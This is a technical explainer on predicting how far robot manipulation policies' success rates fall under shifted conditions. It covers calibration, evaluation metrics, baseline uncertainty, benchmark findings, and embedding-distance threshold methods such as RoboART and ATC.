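# Predicting how much a robot policy's performance will drop outside its training conditions

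## What is predicted, and what "calibrated" means

A robot policy is a learned program that turns camera images, readings of the robot's own state and an instruction into robot actions. Engineers commonly train one by imitation learning, in which they record demonstrations of a task and the program learns to produce the demonstrated action from what the robot observed at that moment. The policy tends to work in conditions like those of the demonstrations. It may keep working under a different lamp or at a different table, or it may fail almost every time, and it is hard to predict which.

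*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind policy trained to grasp objects on a table, using more than 3,000 demonstrations with blocks, plush toys, small cans and artificial fruit in varied positions. Under familiar conditions, the policy succeeded in about 65% of attempts. Changing the table's height reduced success to about 10%, but success stayed roughly constant when a person stood closer to the table than anyone had in the training data. A sensible person might well have expected the opposite, because the demonstrations already varied the objects' positions and a table a few centimetres higher or lower seems a smaller change than a person newly in view.

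Conditions like those of the training data are called nominal, or in-distribution. Shifted, or out-of-distribution (OOD), conditions differ from the training data in some respect. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, note that the field has no agreed precise definition of OOD data, but they do distinguish some kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to a given input stays the same, as when a vision model trained on daytime images has to work at night. In a concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes too. Coloured light is close to a pure covariate shift. A raised table under a fixed overhead camera is arguably a mixture of the two, since an image that looks the same may now require a different reach. The kind of shift doesn't determine how much harm it does, as the example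 of the person by the table shows.

A factor is one thing that can change, such as lighting, background, table height or camera position. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Write $R_{\text{nom}}$ for the success rate in nominal conditions and $R_f$ for the rate when factor $f$ has changed. The drop is then

$$D_f = R_{\text{nom}} - R_f ,$$

in percentage points. For the changed table it is 55 points. Dividing by $R_{\text{nom}}$ gives the relative drop, here about 85% of the original success. The two can tell different stories. With invented numbers, a fall from 90% to 60% and a fall from 40% to 10% are both drops of 30 points, but the relative drop is a third in one case and three quarters in the other. "Drop" without a qualifier means the difference in points.

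### Why hardware trials are scarce

The obvious way to estimate $R_f$ is to change the factor and count successes. This requires hardware trials, meaning attempts by the real robot, which can be short. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with simulated and physical tasks, reports 180 physical trials in 202 minutes, or a little over a minute each, using a standardised reset procedure. That time covers resets, computation and robot motion, but not the work of changing a factor, such as raising a table or rehanging a lamp.

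Each added factor multiplies the number of conditions to test. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied only three factors: the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, three table heights and three camera viewpoints. That gave hundreds of valid combinations per task, and they ran 2,331 real trials over three tasks to map them. At RoboDojo's pace, running 20 trials at each of 700 combinations would take about 260 hours of uninterrupted work for one policy on one task, and the trials would have to be repeated if the policy were retrained. *R2S-Eval* (2026) counts the operator's share of such work (running the robot, placing and resetting objects, watching, recording the outcome) and finds that it grows about linearly with the number of tasks or trials.

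So people run few trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts the usual limit for robot manipulation at 10 to 60 trials, and Liao and colleagues say that evaluations in the literature usually have fewer than 15 per task. *XPolicyLab* (2026), which covers testing infrastructure, concludes that the cost of a physical trial now limits progress more than the cost of another simulation run. Some trials should not be run at all, because setting them up can endanger people and the robot. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) gives the examples of scenes with broken glass or with plastic near a stove.

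A predictor is any procedure that estimates a policy's success rate or performance drop under a condition before anyone tests that condition on hardware. Majumdar and colleagues divide prediction into two tasks. The first is to rank the factors by how much they degrade the policy, which is enough for choosing where to collect more training data. The second is to predict $R_f$ itself for every factor, which is necessary for deciding where a robot may work. Warning of failures at runtime is a separate problem, because it concerns the attempt in progress, whereas a predicted success rate is an average over many future attempts.

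### Three meanings of "calibrated"

Papers on this subject use "calibrated" to mean different things, and a predictor can be calibrated in one sense but badly miscalibrated in another.

Threshold calibration is the weakest. Majumdar and colleagues give each camera observation an anomaly score, which grows with its distance from the training observations as the policy internally represents them. They flag an observation when its score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and they take the unflagged share as the predicted success rate:

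$$\hat R_f = 1 - \alpha_f ,$$

where $\alpha_f$ is the anomaly rate, the share of observations flagged under factor $f$. To fix $\tau$ they work backwards from nominal performance. If the policy succeeds 65% of the time in nominal conditions, $\tau$ should flag 35% of nominal observations. The exact rule comes from conformal prediction, a way of setting thresholds from held-out scores: sort the $n$ scores of nominal observations that the policy did not train on, and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)R_{\text{nom}} \rceil$. With 100 held-out scores and a nominal rate of 65%, that is the 66th smallest. A new nominal observation then exceeds the threshold with probability at most 35%, provided that it is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order in which they all arrived carries no information.

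Prediction calibration is a stricter standard that requires predicted rates to match measured ones. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) explains the general idea that events given a probability of 0.8 should happen about 80% of the time. Similarly, across all the conditions where the predictor's output was 40%, a robot should succeed in about 40% of its trials.

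Medical statisticians distinguish several grades of calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, start with mean calibration, where the average prediction equals the average outcome. This is easy to satisfy by accident, since errors in opposite directions cancel. "Moderate" calibration requires predictions to agree with outcomes at every predicted level, and they cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it to draw the calibration curve precisely. Robot evaluations are far smaller. Even the unusually large study by Majumdar and colleagues ran only twenty-odd trials per policy for each of twelve factors. With so little data, Van Calster and colleagues would settle for "weak" calibration, which checks the overall bias and whether the predictions are too spread out or too bunched together.

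Interval calibration means that a predictor's intervals contain the true success rate as often as its stated confidence implies. If it gives intervals such as "between 30% and 50%, with 90% confidence" for many conditions, nine in ten should contain the true rate. In practice, researchers compare the intervals with a measured rate, which is also noisy. With 20 trials, each success or failure changes the measured rate by five percentage points.

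Conformal prediction can produce intervals with a coverage guarantee, but *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) stresses that the coverage is an average over cases. Intervals could contain the true value in every easy condition and miss it in the hard ones. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the old ones, which they may not do under shifted conditions. *JUCAL* (2026), on uncertainty in classifiers, warns that a change in the inputs alone can make conformal coverage fail catastrophically.

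Calibrating the threshold does little by itself to make predictions accurate, as an invented predictor shows. It replaces the anomaly score with a random number between 0 and 1 and flags observations that score above 0.65. It flags 35% of nominal observations, as intended, but also 35% of observations with a person by the table and 35% of those with the table at a new height, because the random numbers do not depend on the scene. It therefore predicts a 65% success rate in every condition. Majumdar and colleagues measured 65% with a person by the table and 10% with the table at a new height, so the prediction is right for the first and 55 points too high for the second. An interval of 10 points either side would miss the table-height result by 45 points, whatever its stated confidence level.

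The conformal mathematics still holds here. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the guarantee applies to any score, even random noise, but that the usefulness of the result depends on the score. Van Calster and colleagues make a similar point about medical models. Average predicted risk automatically matches the event rate on the data used to build the model, so the match is uninformative. A distance in the policy's own representation is a better candidate than noise, but the evidence for it has to come from trials in shifted conditions, because any score would produce the match in nominal conditions.

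Calibrated predictions are not necessarily useful. Kuleshov and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always predicts the overall average is calibrated. Such a forecaster could not tell you which factor to worry about. It is even easier to give a correct but useless interval, since "between 0% and 100%" always contains the true value.

### The scores

Suppose there are $m$ conditions with measured success rates $R_1,\dots,R_m$ and predictions $\hat R_1,\dots,\hat R_m$. The plainest score is the mean absolute error,

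$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\hat R_i - R_i| ,$$

which reads directly in points of success rate. Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs lie to a rising straight line. With $\bar R$ and $\bar{\hat R}$ for the two averages,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(\hat R_i-\bar{\hat R})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat R_i-\bar{\hat R})^2}} .$$

Spearman correlation is the same formula applied to ranks instead of rates. Without ties it reduces to

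$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)} ,$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a condition's measured rank and its predicted rank. Both correlations run from −1 to 1.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, found both wanting when they compared simulated with real results. Pearson penalises a predictor that gets the order right along a curve, and when the true rates lie close together it swings with trial noise. Spearman treats all ranking mistakes alike, whether the two items differ by one point or by fifty. Their remedy was the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

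$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{1\le j\le m}\ |R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(\hat R_i<\hat R_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big] .$$

The bracket equals 1 when the predictor puts $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. MMRV takes the worst such mistake for each item, measured by the gap in real performance between the two items, and averages over all items. A perfect ranking gives 0, and an MMRV of 0.06 means that the worst mistake per item averages six points. Li and colleagues applied it to policies, but the formula works equally well for conditions.

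The table applies the scores to five conditions and four predictors. All of its success rates are invented, in percent.

| | Measured | Too low | Near swaps | Far swaps | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 65 | 45 | 60 | 65 | 47 |
| Condition B | 60 | 40 | 65 | 45 | 47 |
| Condition C | 45 | 25 | 40 | 60 | 47 |
| Condition D | 40 | 20 | 45 | 25 | 47 |
| Condition E | 25 | 5 | 25 | 40 | 47 |
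| Spearman | | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | undefined |
| Pearson | | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.56 | undefined |
| MAE (points) | | 20 | 4 | 12 | 12.4 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The two "swaps" predictors have the same Spearman correlation, though one swaps two conditions that are 5 points apart and the other swaps two that are 15 points apart. MMRV distinguishes them. The "too low" predictor scores perfectly on all three ranking and correlation measures, yet its predictions are 20 points too low in every condition. The constant predictor has a lower mean absolute error, even though it contains no information about which condition is worse. A paper could therefore miss a constant offset if it reports only correlations, or an inability to rank conditions if it reports only average error.

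The bias matters when someone applies a cut-off. If a deployment requires 50% success, the "too low" predictor rules out all five conditions, including the two that would pass. Van Calster and colleagues describe a real medical example with two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that ranked patients about equally well. With the usual 20% cut-off, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, and the one that overestimated risk selected 206.

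Robotics has a case similar to the "too low" column. The Gemini Robotics Team ran a policy inside a world model, a learned video model that generates what the robot would see after its actions. Across four kinds of change to the scene, the predicted success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the real ones and an MMRV of 0.06, but they were lower than the real rates. With only four kinds of change, a shift in one point can alter the correlation a lot.

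A score also depends on which items it compares. *H2RBench* (2026), a simulated benchmark for policies that learn partly from human demonstrations, reports a Pearson correlation of 0.894, a Spearman correlation of 0.851 and an MMRV of 0.06 between simulated and real performance. The correlations pool results from four methods on four tasks, while the MMRV compares methods within each task and is then averaged across tasks. Pooling probably inflates the correlations, because part of the agreement can come from some tasks being harder than others both in simulation and in reality.

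A constant bias may not affect the predicted drop, depending on how the drop is calculated. If a predictor is 20 points too low in both nominal and shifted conditions, subtracting its shifted prediction from its nominal prediction gives the correct drop. But subtracting its shifted prediction from the *measured* nominal rate makes every drop 20 points too large.

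## Measuring the baseline and choosing the shifts

Every drop starts from the nominal success rate, so an error in that one number carries over into the estimate for every factor. With the usual number of trials the error is large. Take an invented policy that succeeds in 20 of 30 nominal trials. Its measured rate $\hat p$ is 67%, and a standard interval around it comes from a formula that the statistician E. B. Wilson published in 1927:

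$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of trials and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 20 out of 30 the interval runs from about 49% to 81%, so the policy might fail half the time or only one time in five. Four times as many trials with the same share of successes would roughly halve the width, to between 58% and 74%.

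Suppose the predicted success rate with the lamp moved is 40%, and that this is exactly right. The predicted drop is 27 points, but uncertainty about the baseline alone means the true drop could be anywhere from 9 to 41 points. If the 40% is instead measured, from 12 successes in 30 trials, the interval for the drop widens to between 2 and 48 points (by Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals), so 60 hardware trials would barely show that there is a drop at all.

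The threshold method of Majumdar and colleagues uses the baseline twice, once to set the threshold and once to calculate the drop. Given 100 held-out scores, a baseline of 49% puts the threshold at the 50th smallest score, and a baseline of 81% puts it at the 82nd. In a condition that looks just like the training data, the predicted rate moves with the baseline, so the predicted drop stays near zero. If the method flags every observation, the predicted rate is zero whatever the baseline is, so any error in the baseline carries over in full to the predicted drop.

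Nominal trials also have to cover the range of nominal conditions, or the baseline may come out too high. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) identifies this fault in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark that counts how many instructions a policy completes in a chain of five. In the training data the blocks start in many different poses, but the official test always starts them in the same ones. When Jiang and colleagues drew new starting poses from the training range, the average for a policy called X-VLA fell from 4.17 completed instructions to 3.14. The averages for two older policies fell by 0.75 and 0.50. If an engineer testing the effect of a new lamp uses one convenient layout in the nominal trials and varies the layout only in the shifted trials, they will mistakenly attribute the layout's effect to the lamp. Huang, Zhang and colleagues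 (2026) guard against this in *VLA-REPLICA*, a benchmark on a low-cost real arm, by extracting the objects' positions from their demonstrations and choosing varied nominal test scenes from inside that range.

### A lower bound from few trials

Someone who has to vouch for a minimum success rate needs only the lower side of the interval. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, revive a little-used bound for this purpose. The better-known Clopper–Pearson bound is the success rate at which a policy would match or beat the observed count only 5% of the time. Because successes come in whole numbers, that rule cannot be wrong exactly 5% of the time for every true rate, and it errs on the cautious side. Vincent and colleagues remove the excess caution with a random number. For $k$ successes in $n$ trials, draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1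 and find the success rate $p$ at which

$$\Pr(X<k)+u\,\Pr(X=k)=1-\alpha ,$$

where $X$ is the number of successes in $n$ trials at rate $p$, and $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level. Setting $u=0$ gives the Clopper–Pearson bound for $k$ successes, and $u=1$ gives the one for $k+1$. For 20 successes in 30 trials at 95% confidence, the result lies between 50.1% and 53.5%, depending on the draw. The price is that two people with identical data can report different bounds, and the guarantee fails if anyone redraws until the number looks good.

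Vincent and colleagues also compute the average gap between the lower bound and the true success rate, using the true rate that makes this gap largest. With 50 trials at 95% confidence, the gap is about 12 percentage points. This calculation needs no data, so an engineer can use it to choose the number of trials in advance. The researchers tested the method in simulation by building 100 bounds for each of five tasks, using 40 runs per bound, and the bounds held between 90% and 97% of the time.

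The guarantee requires independent trials under unchanging conditions. It fails if testers keep running trials until enough succeed, or if the light changes during testing, as it does at sunset. The bound also applies only to the environment in which the trials took place. For example, in one experiment a real robot tried to pour ice from a red cup in two settings absent from its training, with 50 trials in each. It succeeded 38 times when no other red object was in view, which gives a lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate, but only 4 times when another red object was in view, which gives a lower bound of 3.5%.

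An upper bound on the performance drop requires an upper bound on the nominal success rate and a lower bound on the shifted success rate. If each has 97.5% confidence, both hold together with at least 95% confidence.

### Choosing the factors

A list of factors usually starts with someone's guess about what will vary at the site. Guesses about which of those changes will hurt performance are less reliable. In simulations by Vincent and colleagues, colour changes greatly reduced performance in two of the five tasks but had little effect in the other three, and the researchers could not explain why. A useful list therefore includes some changes that look harmless.

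An engineer can change factors one at a time or together. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark with 28 tasks, does both. It tests 18 changes individually, including changes to colours, textures, camera pose, distracting objects, the wording of the instruction and the objects' starting positions, and then tests everything at once. Testing changes individually shows what to fix. A combined test is closer to a real site, where the lighting, table and clutter may all differ, but the cause of a failure is unclear. The combined drop also may not equal the sum of the single-factor drops.

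The size of each change matters too, because a policy can seem robust to small changes and still fail more often under larger ones. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) scattered objects over increasingly wide areas in two simple simulated tasks. One policy they tested was $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model, which is a policy built on a network already trained on images and text. It succeeded in 95% of runs with objects moved within a 10 cm range, 95% at 20 cm, and 62.5% at 30 cm.

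Some changes improve performance. Morgan and colleagues found that enlarging the object the robot handles often raised success, since a bigger banana, for example, is easier to scoop. The drop is then negative, so a predictor that can output only positive drops will get these cases wrong.

### Whether the change reaches the policy

A change in the room does not always change the policy's input. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) trained four policies on the same 50 demonstrations of putting a green ball into a basket. Each policy made ten attempts at about 519 lux and ten at about 45 lux. Together they succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in the brighter light and 19 of 40 in the dimmer light, and no policy's count changed by more than one.

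The policies hardly saw any dim images, so the results don't show that they tolerate dim light. The wrist camera's recorded images were on average 19% darker in the dim light, and the front camera's were only 3% darker. Automatic exposure, which was on for both cameras, probably made up for most of the lost light. Cowling ran no comparison with the exposure locked, so this explanation is inferred from the images and the settings.

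The trials also provide little information about any single policy. The 95% intervals for the individual changes extend roughly 40 points either way. For ACT, a small policy without robot pretraining, the interval runs from a 45-point fall to a 29-point rise. Ten trials per condition would detect a fall from 70% to 40% only about 12% of the time. Pooling all four policies narrows the interval to between a 23-point fall and a 19-point rise, so a drop large enough to matter in practice is still possible. The operator also ran one block of ten trials twice by mistake, which showed the noise directly. The policy succeeded seven times in both runs, but the outcomes matched at only six of the ten ball positions, about as often as chance would produce.

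Cowling recommends logging the camera settings and comparing the images with the training recordings. In this case, the comparison showed that the nominal lighting shifted the colours further from the training images than the low lighting did. The nominal light matched the demonstrations in lux, but the front camera's images were 47% more saturated than the training images, while the low-light images had nearly the same saturation.

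Locking the camera exposure at the training setting isolates the policy's own tolerance of dark images. For a deployment forecast, it makes more sense to leave automatic exposure on, as it will be on site.

### Whether nominal success predicts the drop

With a baseline and a list of shifts in hand, the cheapest possible predictor would use the baseline alone. Image classification offers a precedent. Recht and colleagues built a fresh test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the ranking of classifiers hardly changed, as Jiang and colleagues recount. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, then compared many classifiers under many kinds of shift. Shifted accuracy often rose with nominal accuracy along something close to a straight line, once they had rescaled both:

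$$\Phi^{-1}(R_f)\approx a_f+b_f\,\Phi^{-1}(R_{\text{nom}}) ,$$

where $R$ stands for accuracy and $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Anyone who knew $a_f$ and $b_f$ from older models could read off a new model's shifted accuracy from its nominal accuracy. The relation had exceptions even among classifiers. It was weaker for some artificial corruptions of small images and for tissue slides from hospitals outside the training data.

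Even a perfect line would have limited use for robots, because each factor has its own $a_f$ and $b_f$, and fitting them takes shifted trials with several policies. One policy's nominal rate is not enough to determine whether changing the lamp or the table height would reduce its performance more.

Some robot evidence supports the line. Huang and colleagues tested seven policies on tasks like those in the demonstrations, then on versions with new colours, new shapes or unfamiliar counts, such as pressing a button twice after training on one and three presses. The table averages their results over the eight tasks that appear in both tests. DiT-D and DiT-F are two versions of a policy trained from scratch.

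| Policy | Nominal (%) | Shifted (%) | Drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 55 | 35 | 20 | 36% |
| $\pi_0$ | 35 | 30 | 5 | 14% |
| SmolVLA | 25 | 30 | −5 | −20% |
| X-VLA | 17.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 57% |
| ACT | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 50% |
| DiT-D | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| DiT-F | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 67% |

Apart from two ties, the order of the policies stays the same under the shift. The best policy lost the most points but still finished first, while SmolVLA gained five. Each rate comes from 40 trials, so five points is a difference of two trials, and most of the smaller drops could be noise.

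The line fails badly on a harder test, comparing policies with nearly equal baselines. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, had a two-armed robot clean a dish with a sponge. In nominal conditions, $\pi_0$, an earlier relative of $\pi_{0.5}$, succeeded 87% of the time and ACT 86%. After they moved the objects around, the rates were 85% and 36%. With unfamiliar objects in random positions, the rates were 81% and 12%, which are drops of 6 and 74 points from the baselines. Some of these percentages are impossible with the stated 50 trials, since each trial changes the rate by two points, but the gap is too wide for that to matter. A plausible explanation for the gap is that $\pi_0$ had already trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, whereas ACT learned the task from scratch, though the two also differ in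 many other ways.

In Colosseum V2, ACT had a better baseline than $\pi_{0.5}$ but was more fragile under visual changes. ACT succeeded in 29.2% of unaltered single-arm runs against 21.2% for $\pi_{0.5}$, and in 44.5% of two-arm runs against 12.6%. Morgan and colleagues report that visual changes cut ACT's success by about 29% on average in both sets, and $\pi_{0.5}$'s by 8% and 10%. They sometimes mix percentage points with relative changes, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its exact size.

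These results are compatible because Huang and colleagues compared policies whose baselines ranged from 7.5% to 55%, and a policy that starts far ahead can lose a lot and stay ahead. Nominal success is therefore somewhat useful for choosing among policies of very different strength, but it doesn't predict well how much any one of them will lose.

### When a small drop is a bad sign

Morgan and colleagues also changed the instructions. They paraphrased them, deleted them, replaced them with random English words, or swapped in the instruction for a different task. ACT's performance barely dropped under any of these changes. Paraphrases changed it by less than one percent on average, while $\pi_{0.5}$ fell by 19% and 24%. They suspect that ACT ignores the instruction. They did not test this directly, but it's hard to see what else would explain the result with the wrong instruction, since a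 policy that followed it would attempt the other task and fail the original one. The large drop of $\pi_{0.5}$ in that condition is partly evidence that it follows its instructions.

Jiang and colleagues deliberately built a policy with this defect. It cannot read instructions and looks up each task by number, yet it scored between 92% and 100% on the four parts of LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark. Rewording the instructions could not lower its score if the task numbers stayed the same.

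A low baseline also keeps drops small because success cannot fall below zero, so the drop $D_f$ can never exceed $R_{\text{nom}}$. *When Absolute State Fails* (2026) compares policies that differ in how they encode the robot's own position and movements. One went from 50% success in nominal conditions to 25% in shifted ones, and another stayed at 20% in both. Ranking by drop would put the second policy first, even though it succeeded less often in both conditions. A third fell by only five points, from 5% to zero, but its movements in the shifted condition were so dangerous that the researchers halted the test.

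The same floor can mislead researchers. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, unfamiliar objects in random positions lowered $\pi_0$'s average success by 13.8 points from 72.3%, and lowered that of two other vision-language-action models by about 7 points from about 13%. The weaker models lost half as many points, but a larger share of their nominal success (roughly half, against 19% for $\pi_0$). They did almost as badly with familiar objects in new places as with unfamiliar ones, which Zhang and colleagues took to mean that they understood objects better than ACT did. But on the dish task the two weaker models and ACT all ended up at 12% or 13%, so the weaker models' scores may have dropped less only because they were already low. Morgan and colleagues sensibly exclude tasks with under 10% nominal success from their averages for each change.

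### Which factors hurt most

Changes of position and viewpoint substantially reduced success in several recent studies. In Colosseum V2, randomising the objects' starting positions hurt performance most among the physical changes, and it cut $\pi_{0.5}$'s success by 12.9% in single-arm tasks and 51.4% in two-arm tasks. In RoboLab, $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 60% when Yang and colleagues moved the wrist camera and 85% when they moved the external camera. Clutter can reduce success just as much. *Direct Action-Manifold Modeling for Efficient and Robust Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that one policy on a real robot completed 32 of 54 pick-and-place trials in cluttered scenes, while two others completed 2 and 0. Every policy in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* struggled with unseen objects.

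Findings differ most on lighting. In the earlier work that Cowling summarizes, lighting was among the easier factors in one real-robot study, among the most damaging in the original Colosseum benchmark, and much less harmful than a change of camera viewpoint in a later simulated suite. Cowling suggests that part of the disagreement comes from the camera, because a simulator alters the image directly, whereas a real camera first adjusts its exposure.

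That can't be the whole explanation, because RoboLab is also simulated and lighting affects its policies differently. Yang and colleagues describe the models as robust to lighting, and $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs across four lighting changes. But $\pi_0$ succeeded in 70% of runs in dim light, 6.7% with changes in the light's colour, and none with strong shadows or overexposure. The samples are small and cover two easy tasks, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 100% and 0%.

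Much of this evidence comes from simulators, and its transfer to hardware is uneven. Morgan and colleagues repeated five tasks on a real arm with ACT under seven conditions, running 20 trials per task and condition. The simulated success rates accounted for about half of the variation in the real ones ($R^2=0.49$). When they divided each rate by the corresponding nominal rate, simulation and hardware differed by 12.3 points on average. They tested only one policy, so their results don't show whether a simulator would also reproduce differences between policies, such as the one between $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ under strong shadows.

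## Predicting the drop from distances in the policy's embedding space

The baseline is the same whether a lamp is moved or a table is raised, so a predictor also needs a measurement that varies with the factor being changed. The threshold method of Majumdar and colleagues uses an observation's distance from the training data in the policy's embedding space. Their full system, RoboART (for "robotics automated red teaming"), applies the method to conditions that nobody has set up yet by editing photographs from nominal conditions to show the change. The robot only has to run the nominal trials that set the baseline.

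### From an edited photograph to a predicted drop

RoboART starts from the policy, its nominal success rate $R_{\text{nom}}$ and two sets of nominal images. The reference set $S_{\text{nom}}$ can come from the training data, while the validation set $S_{\text{val}}$ holds images that the policy did not train on. Every image shows the first moment of an attempt.

For each factor, an image-editing model (Google's Imagen 3) edits nominal images according to a written instruction, such as to add a large black trash can at the edge of the mat without covering any objects on it. The robot has one camera overhead and one on its wrist, and the model edits the two views separately. It produces four candidates per image. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, compares them with the original and either picks the best one or rejects all four, in which case the image is discarded.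 Majumdar and colleagues give this second model a shortened instruction because the full one made it reject many acceptable edits.

The surviving images form the set $S_f$ for factor $f$, and the policy processes each of them. Both policies in the study are diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a motion. The policy guides this refinement with an array of numbers that it computes from the camera images, the robot's joint readings and a marker for the object to grasp. RoboART uses this array as the embedding $\phi(o)$ of an observation $o$. If a policy has learned to ignore the background, a new background should barely change its embedding. The same edited image can therefore lie close to the training data for one policy and far from it for another.

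RoboART measures the distance between two observations by the angle between their embeddings:

$$d(o,o') = 1-\frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o')}{\lVert\phi(o)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(o')\rVert} .$$

The anomaly score of an observation is its average distance from the $k$ reference images nearest to it, which form the set $N_k(o)$:

$$s(o)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o'\in N_k(o)} d(o,o') .$$

Suppose a policy's embeddings have only two numbers. An edited image has the embedding $(0.6,\,0.8)$, and the reference set contains $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and $(1,\,0)$. The distances are 0.04 and 0.40, so the score is 0.04 with $k=1$ and 0.22 with $k=2$. A single similar reference image is enough for a low score when $k=1$, but several have to be similar when $k$ is larger.

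RoboART then applies the threshold rule from the first section. The scores of the $n$ validation images are sorted from smallest to largest, and the threshold is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)R_{\text{nom}}\rceil$. The predicted success rate $\hat R_f$ is the share of images in $S_f$ whose scores don't exceed the threshold. With 100 validation images and a nominal success rate of 65%, the threshold is again the 66th smallest score. In a hypothetical case where 90 of 100 images edited to show a raised table score above it, the predicted success rate is 10% and the predicted drop is 55 points.

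### One fitted point

The conformal guarantee limits how many nominal images RoboART flags, but it doesn't imply that the policy fails on the flagged ones. It also doesn't apply to the edited images, because they are deliberately made unlike the nominal ones.

To see what the prediction relies on, suppose that the edits are perfect, so that they match the first images of real attempts in the new condition. Each attempt succeeds or fails, and RoboART either flags its first image or doesn't. Attempts that fail and carry a flag count equally in the predicted and the real failure rate, which leaves

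$$\hat R_f-R_f=\Pr(\text{failure, not flagged})-\Pr(\text{success, flagged}) .$$

The prediction is right when missed failures and false alarms are equally common. In nominal conditions the threshold makes them equal, but both can be large. The random-number predictor from the first section flags 35% of images regardless of outcome, so about 23% of nominal attempts are missed failures and another 23% are false alarms. RoboART assumes that the two stay equally common in a shifted condition, which the nominal data can't confirm.

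Other rules would fit the nominal rate about as well. One could flag only the images that score higher than every validation image, count those as failures, and assume that the rest succeed at the nominal rate. This rule would flag about 1% of nominal images and predict a nominal rate of 64%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it flags 40 of the 100 images of the raised table. It then predicts a success rate of 60% of 65%, or 39%, while RoboART's rule predicts 10%. Both rules use the same embeddings and distances, so the only way to choose between them is to run trials with the table raised.

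The predicted drop also depends on the baseline, which is hard to justify. Suppose that nominal scores follow a bell curve and that a new lamp raises every score by one standard deviation. For a policy with 65% nominal success, predicted success falls to 27%, a drop of 38 points. For a policy with 95% nominal success, it falls to 74%, a drop of 21 points, although the lamp moved the images by the same amount. The first drop is larger because a nominal rate of 65% puts the threshold near the middle of the distribution, where scores are densest and a small shift carries many images across it. If many of the nominal failures have causes that don't show in the first image, such as a slipping grip, the threshold lies among images that the policy handles well.

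The rule fails for very good policies. When $R_{\text{nom}}$ is greater than $n/(n+1)$, the threshold would have to be the $(n+1)$-th smallest of $n$ scores, which doesn't exist. With 100 validation images this happens above 99.0%, and after 30 successes in 30 nominal trials it happens with any number of images. The usual convention in conformal prediction is to set the threshold to infinity, but RoboART would then flag nothing and predict 100% success in every condition. Entering a lower nominal rate would be more sensible, since 30 successes in 30 trials are compatible with a true rate of 89% (the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval). With 89%, the threshold is the 90th smallest of 100 scores.

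### The same rule for image classifiers

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, had already used almost the same rule for classifiers. Their method is called average thresholded confidence, or ATC. A classifier gives each input $x$ a probability for every possible label, and ATC turns these into a confidence score $s(x)$. The score can be the largest of the probabilities or the negative entropy, which is high when one label takes most of the probability. ATC picks the threshold $t$ at which the share of validation inputs scoring below $t$ equals the classifier's error rate on them. The predicted accuracy on $m$ new inputs without labels is the share that reach the threshold:

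$$\hat A=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf 1[s(x_j)\ge t] .$$

Like RoboART, ATC sets its threshold using one known success rate, then predicts performance in the new condition from unlabelled inputs. ATC's task is easier in two respects. It uses real images from the new condition, and its validation images are labelled, so the error rate and the threshold come from the same examples. RoboART takes its success rate from one set of trials and its threshold from a separate set of images.

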